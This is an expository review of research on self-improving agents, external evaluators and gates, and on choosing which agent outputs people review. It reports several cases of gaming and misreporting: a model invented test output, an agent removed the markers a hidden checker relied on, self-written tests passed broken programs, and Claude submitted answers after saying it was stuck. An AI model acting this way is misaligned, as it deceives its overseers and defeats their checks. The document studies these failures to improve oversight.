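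The system's standard for keeping changes is unusually loose. It archives any version that runs and can still edit code, even if that version scores worse than its parent. The benchmark score affects how often the system picks a version for further editing. Versions with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be picked, but every version has some chance.

The best version solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agent had given itself finer editing tools. It had also changed itself to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra attempts.

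Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Editing only the latest version gained almost nothing, because one bad edit holds back every later version. Always editing the best version gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, two thirds of the full gain, and sometimes editing weaker versions added the other 10. Two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than the ones they were edited from, so a rule that rejected every edit that lowered the score would have blocked the path to that agent.

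When the unimproved starting agent made all the edits, the gain was still 19 points, so a little over a third of the full gain depended on the editor getting better. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of 8 to 10 points are probably not noise, although the standard deviation covers only the full system.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the benchmark scores. The version that always edits the latest code lacks both the archive and guidance from the scores. A system that picked from the archive at random would have separated their effects.

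The 38.0% on Polyglot is also too high. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2%. The gain so shrinks from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect after choosing the best of many versions on only 50 tasks.

Tasks that weren't used to select the changes give a fairer test of them. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there, so many of its changes were of general use. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Results were also mixed when the model was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The changes made on SWE-bench Verified raised the score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, but those made on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

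### An agent that removed the evidence

When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test run that had never happened. In one log, it wrote a command, the output of six passing Django tests and a summary of what each test had verified, all without calling a tool.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with their system. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A checker hidden from the agent then looked for those markers in the model's text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent got a score from 0 to 2, based on three tasks.

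One version scored 1.67 through genuine fixes, such as deleting invented tool output. Another scored the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model could still invent test runs, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The agent could not alter the criterion or the verdict, so this was an external check in the sense used so far. But the agent could alter the log that the checker read, which shows that the evidence must also be protected from the agent. The edit may not have been a deliberate trick, since it replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, but a gate based on the score will keep it either way. Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when the agent could read the checking code.

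### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

The same loop can improve programs other than the agent. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a database of programs. In each round, Gemini models receive some earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. An evaluator scores the edited program, which then goes into the database.

The user writes the evaluator, a function that scores a candidate with one or more numbers. It may run for seconds or use around 100 hours of computing. To save time, the user can order the tests from easiest to hardest so that weak candidates drop out early. A model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity.

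Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for methods that need fewer. AlphaEvolve's evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications each program achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. It also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so a method had to work exactly. One program found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

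AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny (one bound moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924), but the check is exact enough to show that they are real. Google also used the system on its own infrastructure, where it sped up the training of the language model behind AlphaEvolve.

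The evaluator is only partly responsible for AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve did better with stronger models, and for some matrix sizes it got further when researchers put their own ideas into the starting program. Building the evaluator also takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions.

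Google's particular engineering may matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In a better-controlled comparison, the system also beat two other open systems on six of nine problems with the same budget.

### Changing the evaluator during the search

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the candidates. Scientific papers, for example, have no test suite. A model could grade them instead, but a fixed grader may have faults that the search ends up exploiting.

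*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the grader improve too. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that picks versions for editing by how well their descendants have done. The search runs in epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades all the work.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on examples with trusted labels, such as proofs that people have graded.
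3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it beats the current evaluator on those examples. A tie changes nothing.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes marks from two graders.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each success rate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. A candidate with 8 successes in 10 tries gets about 0.53, while one with 70 in 100 gets about 0.62 and ranks higher. This makes it harder for a candidate to win through a lucky streak.

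A replacement evaluator can still be worse than its predecessor, but by at most 2η if each evaluator's estimated score is within η of its true score on the trusted examples. If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, for example, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse without the estimates showing it.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort passed 68.8% of the held-out tasks with a simple harness. Searching for better agents with a fixed evaluator raised this to 75.0%. The Red Queen system, which added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's tests, reached 82.1%. These percentages all match multiples of 1/112, which suggests that the test set had about 112 tasks or fewer. The two searches would then differ by at most eight tasks, which could be chance. At equal search cost, they had found about equally good agents. The Red Queen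 system pulled ahead only later, after the other search had stopped improving.

The results for writing are harder to interpret because models were also the final judges. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the Red Queen system's writer and 21.8% of papers by the fixed-evaluator writer, at a similar search cost. One of the four was the Red Queen system's own reviewer. Only one reviewer on the panel had not been evolved by a search, and it accepted 2% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 1% of the fixed-evaluator writer's.

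In proof writing, the best evolved prover earned full marks on 48.3% of proofs, compared with 55.0% for a pipeline built by hand in 2025. The evolved prover's average mark was slightly higher (4.33 out of 7, against 4.07), but both differences are within the margin of error.

Changing the evaluator corrected a bias. The fixed search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both groups at similar rates and still judged 80% of the labelled papers correctly. However, equal rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer had read the AI-written ones.

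### Agents that test their own changes

The systems above all keep some check that the agent doesn't write. Guo and colleagues, whose Breakout pilot was mentioned earlier, studied what happens without one. In each of ten rounds, a model edited both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests for that program. The researchers measured real performance in hidden games with slightly different conditions, such as actions that sometimes repeat. They call the difference between the agent's own test results and its score in the hidden games the verifier–deployment gap.

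Seven models each worked on five games with no gate, which gave 35 final programs. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden games. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost 21–0 in the hidden games and its Seaquest program scored zero.

Six of the 15 programs played Pong and lost every point, but that is hardly worse than random play, which loses by 20.7 points on average. Five of the 15 came from a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus. Even so, the self-scores were so uniformly high that the agents could learn little from them about which programs worked.

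Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, the program passed almost all of the model's own tests.

Stricter rules for self-written tests didn't help. One rule allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, and another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. The final Breakout score, averaged over six models, was 9.1 with no rule, 7.3 with the first rule and 6.1 with the second. An agent can keep tightening its tests on situations that rarely come up in the real game.

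### A limit on what any gate can do

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only the evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless edit, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the evidence looks for harmless and harmful edits. The probability of an observable result, such as "all tests pass", can differ between the two kinds of edit, and TV is the largest such difference for any result.

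The proof compares the gate's probability of accepting a harmless edit, 1 − α, with its probability of accepting a harmful one, β. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, and TV is the most that the probability of any outcome determined by the evidence can differ between harmless and harmful edits. So 1 − α − β can't exceed TV, and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose 95% of harmless edits and 85% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests, and the gate uses only the test results. The total variation distance (TV) between the results for harmless and harmful edits is then 0.10, so under any rule the gate's two error rates add up to at least 0.90. Accepting only the edits that pass reaches that minimum, with 5% of harmless edits rejected (α = 0.05) and 85% of harmful ones accepted (β = 0.85). Accepting every edit gives α = 0 and β = 1, for a total of 1.

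In the notation used earlier, 1 − α is t and β is f, so the bound is t − f ≤ TV. It applies to any evidence, regardless of who wrote the tests. Tests the agent writes itself can be informative, and an external audit helps only if it separates harmless edits from harmful ones better than the visible evidence does.

### The sealed gate, step by step

Guo and colleagues' own gate, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), adds evidence that the agent can't see. One round goes as follows:

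1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness runs basic validity checks and rejects the submission if it fails them.
3. The harness runs the agent's tests and records the score, which has no effect on the decision.
4. It runs both the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games. Call their average scores b and c.
5. It sets a tolerance, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min and ρ are constants.
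6. If c ≥ b − δ, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the harness restores the old program and tests.
7. It tells the agent "accept" or "reject" and nothing else.

The hidden games in step 4 are separate from the games used to measure final performance, so the gate doesn't tune the program to the final measurement.

The tolerance stops the gate from rejecting edits over small random differences in score, but it also lets small losses build up. With ρ = 0.1, the gate can accept an edit that lowers a program's score from 14 to 12.6. Ten accepted edits that each lose 10% would leave about 35% of the original score.

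The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, it accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later edits, so the agent's real score stayed at 13.8.

### How much the audit added

SEAL combines an external audit with a saved copy to revert to, and their contributions need to be assessed separately. In the pilot described earlier, where every condition had the same number of proposals, most of the gain came with the gate and the saved copy. The study's main experiment did not match the number of proposals, and its results for the same four models were very different.

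| Comparison | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, equal numbers of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Main experiment, proposals not matched | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |

*Average final Breakout scores for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.5, from Guo and colleagues.*

The external audit accounts for only 1.5 of the 7.7 points gained in the pilot, but 8.2 of the 10.8 gained in the main experiment. The pilot is the fairer comparison, since some of the difference in the main experiment could come from extra search. But the pilot is small, and its number of seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) is unreported. The main experiment used three seeds per model and condition, and its results vary widely. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which was not in the pilot, SEAL averaged 35.1 points, and its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

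The highest scores during the pilot runs also suggest that the gates helped mostly by going back to saved versions of good programs the agents had already found. Ungated runs peaked at 14.6 points on average, about the same as runs with the agent's own tests (14.4) and not far below runs with SEAL (15.8). The ungated runs then lost 6.9 points by the end, while runs with either gate lost 0.5 or less.

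On three other games, SEAL did better than no gate in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score in MsPacman rose from 204 to 1,092. These comparisons don't include a gate that uses the agent's own tests, so they can't show how much the audit added.

A further condition tested whether keeping the audit secret matters. It used the same audit as SEAL, but the agent saw the audit scores after a rejection. On Breakout, this lowered the final score for five of six models and left the sixth unchanged. The average fell from 21.5 to 15.4. Doubao's runs varied widely and account for about 60% of that drop. Without Doubao, the averages are 18.8 and 15.9. Seeing the audit scores may have given the agents something to optimise other than the game.

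### Learners that read the criteria

*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complete leak, in which the learner reads the criteria themselves. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. After each batch of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for GPT-6 Astra to use. If a batch had at least two fewer successes than the best one so far, the system rolled the library back. After five rounds, the researchers froze the library and tested it on 20 new layouts per task.

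The two settings differed only in what the learner could see. In one, it saw recordings of the attempts and whether each had succeeded. In the other, called criteria exposure in the study, it also saw the partial scores and the code that decided success.

The success criteria often required more than the robot's instructions did. In one task that involved pressing numbered buttons, the code required exactly two presses of a blue button between two groups of red presses, but the instruction didn't mention this. For 16 such tasks, the researchers rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and judged every test attempt by both versions.

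| What the learner saw | Success by original criteria | Success by rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| The original criteria as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

*Results for the 16 tasks, with 320 attempts per row.*

Exposing the learner to the original criteria added 24 points when results were scored by those criteria, but nothing when they were scored by rewritten criteria that matched the instruction. On nine other tasks, where the original criteria already matched the instruction, exposure made no clear difference (80.6% with it and 83.3% without). On the button task, the exposed library succeeded on all 20 layouts by the original criteria and on none by the rewritten ones.

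In a second experiment, the learner read the rewritten criteria for ten of the tasks. Its library succeeded 65.0% of the time by those criteria and 13.5% by the original ones. The original criteria contain rules that the learner was never shown, so the drop doesn't show that the library was bad.

The exposed learner's lead didn't carry over to new tasks either. In 200 attempts with each library at ten tasks neither learner had practised, the robot succeeded 65 times with an empty library, 71 times with the exposed library and 80 times with the library built from success and failure alone. About a third of the exposed learner's notes cited the criteria code, which is of little use on a task with different criteria.

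The researchers rewrote the criteria themselves, and only for one benchmark. The 95% interval for how much the lead shrank is wide, from 4.7 to 54.4 points. Still, both verdicts apply to the same recorded attempts, so a difference in the robot's behaviour can't explain the disagreement.

The exposed learner read some useful information about what the benchmark's designers wanted. If the two blue presses matter, the instruction should include them. If they don't, a robot that has learned to make them is worse at the job, even though it scores higher.

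### Faster search and wider coverage

A change can raise an agent's score by helping it find acceptable answers sooner or by letting it submit answers it could not submit before. Lu separates these two effects with the toy program-repair agent described earlier.

The agent repairs a program made of logic gates arranged in a tree, with 4 or 8 inputs. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR, and all start as AND. The agent may change only the gates that a permission list allows. The checker tries the program on every possible input and, if any input gives the wrong answer, returns one such input as a counterexample. One search method tries candidate programs in a fixed order without using the counterexamples. The other uses the same order but skips any candidate that an earlier counterexample rules out.

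| Inputs | Gates the agent may change | Tasks it can solve | Checker calls, ignoring counterexamples | Checker calls, using counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row | 9 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 8 | Bottom row | 81 | 41 | 5.6 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.4 |

*Average checker calls before acceptance, from Lu.*

Lu ran each of these 2,304 tasks with 16 different candidate orders, which makes 36,864 pairs of runs. Counterexamples cut the number of checker calls by up to 99%, but both methods solved exactly the same tasks. (The saving in total computing is smaller, because the agent still has to examine the candidates it skips.)

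An agent's permissions determine which tasks it can solve. Suppose the program should return 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1, but the agent may change only the bottom row, so the top gate remains AND. On the input 1111 0000, the right answer is 1. AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into a 0, so the right half of the tree gives 0 whichever of these gates the agent picks, and the top AND gate then gives 0 too. Permission to change the top gate makes the task solvable, which better search alone can't do.

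The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench Verified seem to come mostly from faster search. The benchmark's tests stayed the same, and better tools helped the same model find patches that would always have passed. The robot learner that read the criteria also got better at passing a fixed check, but for the button task the check required something nobody had asked the robot to do.

Neither effect guarantees that a new version will do better in use. Lu sets separate conditions for that, including fresh tests of the old and new versions on the same tasks, an allowance for the difference between tests and real use, and a limit on the chance of a wrong choice over the whole run. The last condition matters because every useless edit tested is another chance to accept one by luck. A gate with a 5% chance of accepting each useless edit will let through about five of every hundred.

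Restricting what an agent may become can also help the search. *VeriSEA*, which proves that its agents obey given rules, accepts a candidate program only once the proof succeeds. Each call to a model has a formal contract. If the model's output breaks the contract, the program samples again, and it can fall back on a simple procedure that provably satisfies the contract. Later training of the model therefore can't invalidate the proof. On a benchmark where the task is to add annotations so that Dafny can verify a program, *VeriSEA* succeeded on 97.0% of programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. Its developers suggest that the rules help by removing bad candidates early.

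## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

When no program can judge an agent's work well enough, a person has to review it. Agents produce far more than people can read, so operators need a way to choose which outputs to review.

### Five triggers for review

- A fixed rule can send a case to a person because of what is at stake. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a browser agent from Microsoft that always asks before an action it can't undo and never asks before a harmless one, such as scrolling. A model grader decides about the actions in between, such as clicking a button.
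- A score can send over every case below a threshold. The score may be the agent's stated confidence or a model grader's mark.
- Two checks can disagree, for example when the tests pass a patch and a model grader rejects it.
- The agent can ask for help.
- Chance can pick the case. A spot audit is a human review of a random sample of the cases that nothing has flagged.

Systems often combine several triggers for human review. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates to a person if its chance of success looks too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a budget. People can also step in without a trigger, as customer service workers did in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba.

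Selecting outputs by stakes doesn't account for how likely an error is, so reviewers are asked about many actions that are fine. A confidence threshold misses confident mistakes. Selecting outputs on which two checks disagree misses wrong answers that both accept, and these are common when both checks are language models. Errors that no signal flags reach a reviewer only if some outputs are selected at random.

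### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an output has a chance e of being wrong, and a reviewer catches and fixes a share c of errors. An error that gets through costs L, and a review costs k. Without a review, the expected loss is eL. With one, it is k + e(1 − c)L. The review is therefore worth its cost when

e × c × L > k

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to an AI model that checks the figures in short briefs. A lookup takes 3 minutes, a full check takes nine lookups, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check catches every error (c = 1), so it saves time on average when e × 600 minutes is more than 27 minutes, or when the error rate is above 4.5%. If it caught only 80% of errors, the error rate would have to exceed 5.6%.

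A partial check can be worthwhile at lower error rates if the reviewer knows where to look. With one lookup, the model caught 32% of the planted errors, compared with 15% for a random lookup. At the model's catch rate, the first lookup is worthwhile once more than 1.6% of briefs contain an error.

In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, now called the reject option. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of d, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of error is above d. This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer and d = k/L. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces later work back to Chow's result.

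Chow's rule does not account for how well a person would handle the declined case. In 2018, Madras and colleagues included the human expert's decisions in the cost function, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing the problem of learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed that when only accuracy counts, the system should defer if the model's expected error on a case is higher than the expert's. If the model has a 30% chance of error on each of two scans, and the expert has a 20% chance on the first and a 40% chance on the second, only the first should go to the expert, because the expert is more likely than the model to get the second wrong.

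They train a model with one extra output, "defer", beside its ordinary answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which studies experts whose skill changes over time, writes the loss for each training example as

loss = −log P(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

Training raises the probability of deferring to the expert only on examples the expert got right. It requires a record of the expert's answers on the training examples, and the record goes out of date if the expert gets better or more tired.

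A review does harm when it adds more errors than it removes. If a share e of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those but wrongly changes a share d of the correct ones, the review reduces the chance of error by ec − (1 − e)d. With e = 5%, c = 80% and d = 5%, it removes 4 errors per 100 outputs and adds 4.75, so it isn't worth doing even if it is free.

### An example with 1,000 outputs

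Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. A flag marks 150 outputs, including 70 of the wrong ones. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs they read and doesn't change the correct ones.

| What the reviewer reads | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 150 outputs at random | 12 | 88 |
| The 150 flagged outputs | 56 | 44 |
| All 1,000 outputs | 80 | 20 |

Reviewing flagged outputs catches nearly five times as many errors as reading the same amount of randomly chosen output. Whether reviewing only flagged outputs is enough depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. A flagged output has a 47% chance of being wrong, so it is worth reviewing if an error costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a review. For an unflagged output, the chance is 3.5% and the threshold rises to about 35 times.

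To do this calculation, the team must know how many errors the flag misses. Reviewing only the flagged outputs produces 56 corrections but no information about the other 850 outputs. A spot audit of 85 of those would contain about three errors on average. If the reviewer finds exactly three, the 95% interval for the number of errors among all 850 runs from about 6 to 85, so the audit can't distinguish a very good flag from a poor one.

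An audit that finds no errors is also weak evidence. If 30 of the 850 outputs contained errors, one audit of 85 outputs in 25 would include none of them, and a reviewer who misses a fifth of errors would report none in about one audit in 12. Estimating an error rate of about 3.5% to within one percentage point would require reading about 1,300 outputs. At 85 outputs per batch, that would take 16 batches, and the agent and its tasks would have to stay the same throughout.

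*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining flagged and ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, flagged review alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and the combination brought 25. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combination depended less on the flag because ordinary reviews also find errors in unflagged cases. The flagging rates were assumptions, and the simulated reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors sent to them.

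### Confidence as a trigger

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review a confidence threshold saves. Sixteen agent systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

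share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

No clinicians reviewed the answers, so the study assumes a 90% success rate for their reviews. It used half of the cases to choose each threshold and the other half to test whether reliability was at least 76%, with 95% confidence. A threshold that barely meets a target on the cases used to choose it often fails on new ones, so the study aimed for 81% on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with this five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

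| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed, chosen by confidence | Share reviewed, chosen at random | Lowest reviewer success that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 37% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 49% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 48% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 53% | 76.0% |

*Results for a reliability target of 76%, from Chatrath and colleagues. The fourth column follows from the formula and shows how much random review would be needed to reach 81% on the first half of the cases.*

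Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, so it needed about a quarter less review. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence did not help reviewers choose which answers to check. It stated only five different values, and the target could be met only by reviewing everything. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was barely correlated with how well confidence ranked the answers (−0.12), so a benchmark score is a poor predictor of how much review an agent will need.

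The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy may be too high, since low-confidence cases are probably harder for people as well. The last column shows how far reviewer accuracy could fall before each system's threshold failed. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass with reviewers who were right 68% of the time.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *CORA* (2026) uses it for an agent that operates a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent acts alone only if the score is at or below the threshold τ. The user sets a limit α on harm, say 1%.

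1. Collect n past actions, each with its risk score and a label that says whether it was harmful.
2. For each possible τ, count the harmful actions with scores at or below τ.
3. Choose the largest τ for which (count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the count can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no threshold qualifies, so a person must review every action.

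The guarantee is that the next action has at most a 1% chance of being both harmful and carried out without review. It holds even if the risk score is useless, although nearly every action may then need review.

The formula limits harmful actions carried out without review to 1% of all proposed actions, including those held for review. *CORA* describes this as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, which would be a stronger guarantee. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals without review, up to 5% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) covers the more useful limit on errors among released outputs. It uses a related method, Learn-Then-Test, which tests each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of tests.

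The guarantee is also an average over possible samples of past actions, so a particular threshold may do worse. It assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states this condition in its version of the theorem. A new model version, a new group of users or an attacker would break this assumption. The labels must also be correct. If the people who labelled the past actions missed a fifth of the harmful ones at random, a 1% limit would actually allow 1.25%.

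### When agents ask for help

*Magentic-UI* reports an early experiment on selective requests for help. The agent, running GPT-4o, worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling. A second model played the user and had a human-written plan for each task. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user, and it asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

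Even if every one of those requests had turned a failure into a success, they would account for only 10 of the 21.6 points gained. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans, and it supplied the final answer when the agent gave none, which happened on 18% of the questions. When the simulated user was a stronger model without the human plan, accuracy reached 42.6%, with requests on 4.3% of questions. Advice on the plan and a second attempt at the answer probably raised accuracy more than the requests did.

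*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help at the right times. It uses 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or made unclear. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only if the question is about one of these details.

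| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

*Database tasks, with three attempts per task, from Trinh and colleagues.*

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing details. The scoring makes the drop look larger, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every missing detail. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each detail, independently of the others, would resolve all of them in about 15% of tasks. Still, even the best model failed to ask about nearly two fifths of the missing details.

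The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the failures that a model grader classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Training can improve a model's ability to ask for missing details. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of missing details found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Versions trained only on database tasks or only on software tasks also improved on the other kind, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

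An agent could also apply the cost rule to itself and ask for help when the expected benefit is high enough. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out such a rule for an agent that can call on a stronger model, and finds that the rule fails if the agent misjudges its own chance of success.

### What a reviewed case can become

A review produces a corrected output and can also produce a new test. For example, a reviewer who spots the faulty HumanEval program described earlier, which converted every number to an integer, can add a test with a decimal number. That test will catch the same mistake in later programs without another review.

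Reviewed cases can also recalibrate a model grader. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, built this into VeriFine, a system that trains models to explain and choose driving manoeuvres. A grader scores the driving model's reasoning, and the scores serve as training rewards. When progress stalls, or when rewards rise without better driving decisions, the system turns to people:

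1. It picks cases where the grader's verdict is uncertain, inconsistent or especially important.
2. Experts give these cases rough scores.
3. An agent revises the grader's rubric until agreement with the experts stops improving.
4. The experts look at the remaining disputes. They can correct the grader, clarify the rubric or change their own scores.
5. The revised grader selects the next training examples and scores the next round.

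Recalibration was necessary because the errors changed as the driving model improved. The first-round grader's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first set of test scenarios but only 0.07 on a later, harder set. After recalibration, the correlation on the harder set was 0.74. A newer underlying model accounts for part of the graders' overall improvement, but with Claude Opus 5 held fixed, recalibration still raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.85.

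The driving model's reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 67.3 after the first round, 70.6 after the second and 71.6 after the third. Every round started from the same model and had the same training budget, so longer training can't explain the later gains. However, both the grader and the choice of training examples changed between rounds. The main comparisons also don't include a grader recalibrated on randomly chosen cases, so they can't show whether choosing cases carefully produced more benefit from the same amount of human work.

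Outputs that a trigger flags help a team find faults, but they give a misleading picture of how common faults are. In the example above, 47% of the flagged outputs were wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs. A grader's error rates on flagged outputs also don't apply to the rest, so a team should use spot audits to measure those rates.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The reviewer in the example caught 80% of errors. People who review the work of AI systems have done much worse in experiments.

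In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. On a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks provided. Participants resolved only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time went on fixing it. Advanced programmers resolved the defect 57% of the time and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

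Experts in the subject do only a little better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's grades for teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct grades. At these rates, a reviewer who read all 1,000 outputs in the example would fix 44 errors and create 90, if every objection to a correct output led to a wrong change.

Real errors are usually rarer than in these experiments, and rare errors are easier to miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked 1,053 paid testers for permission to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

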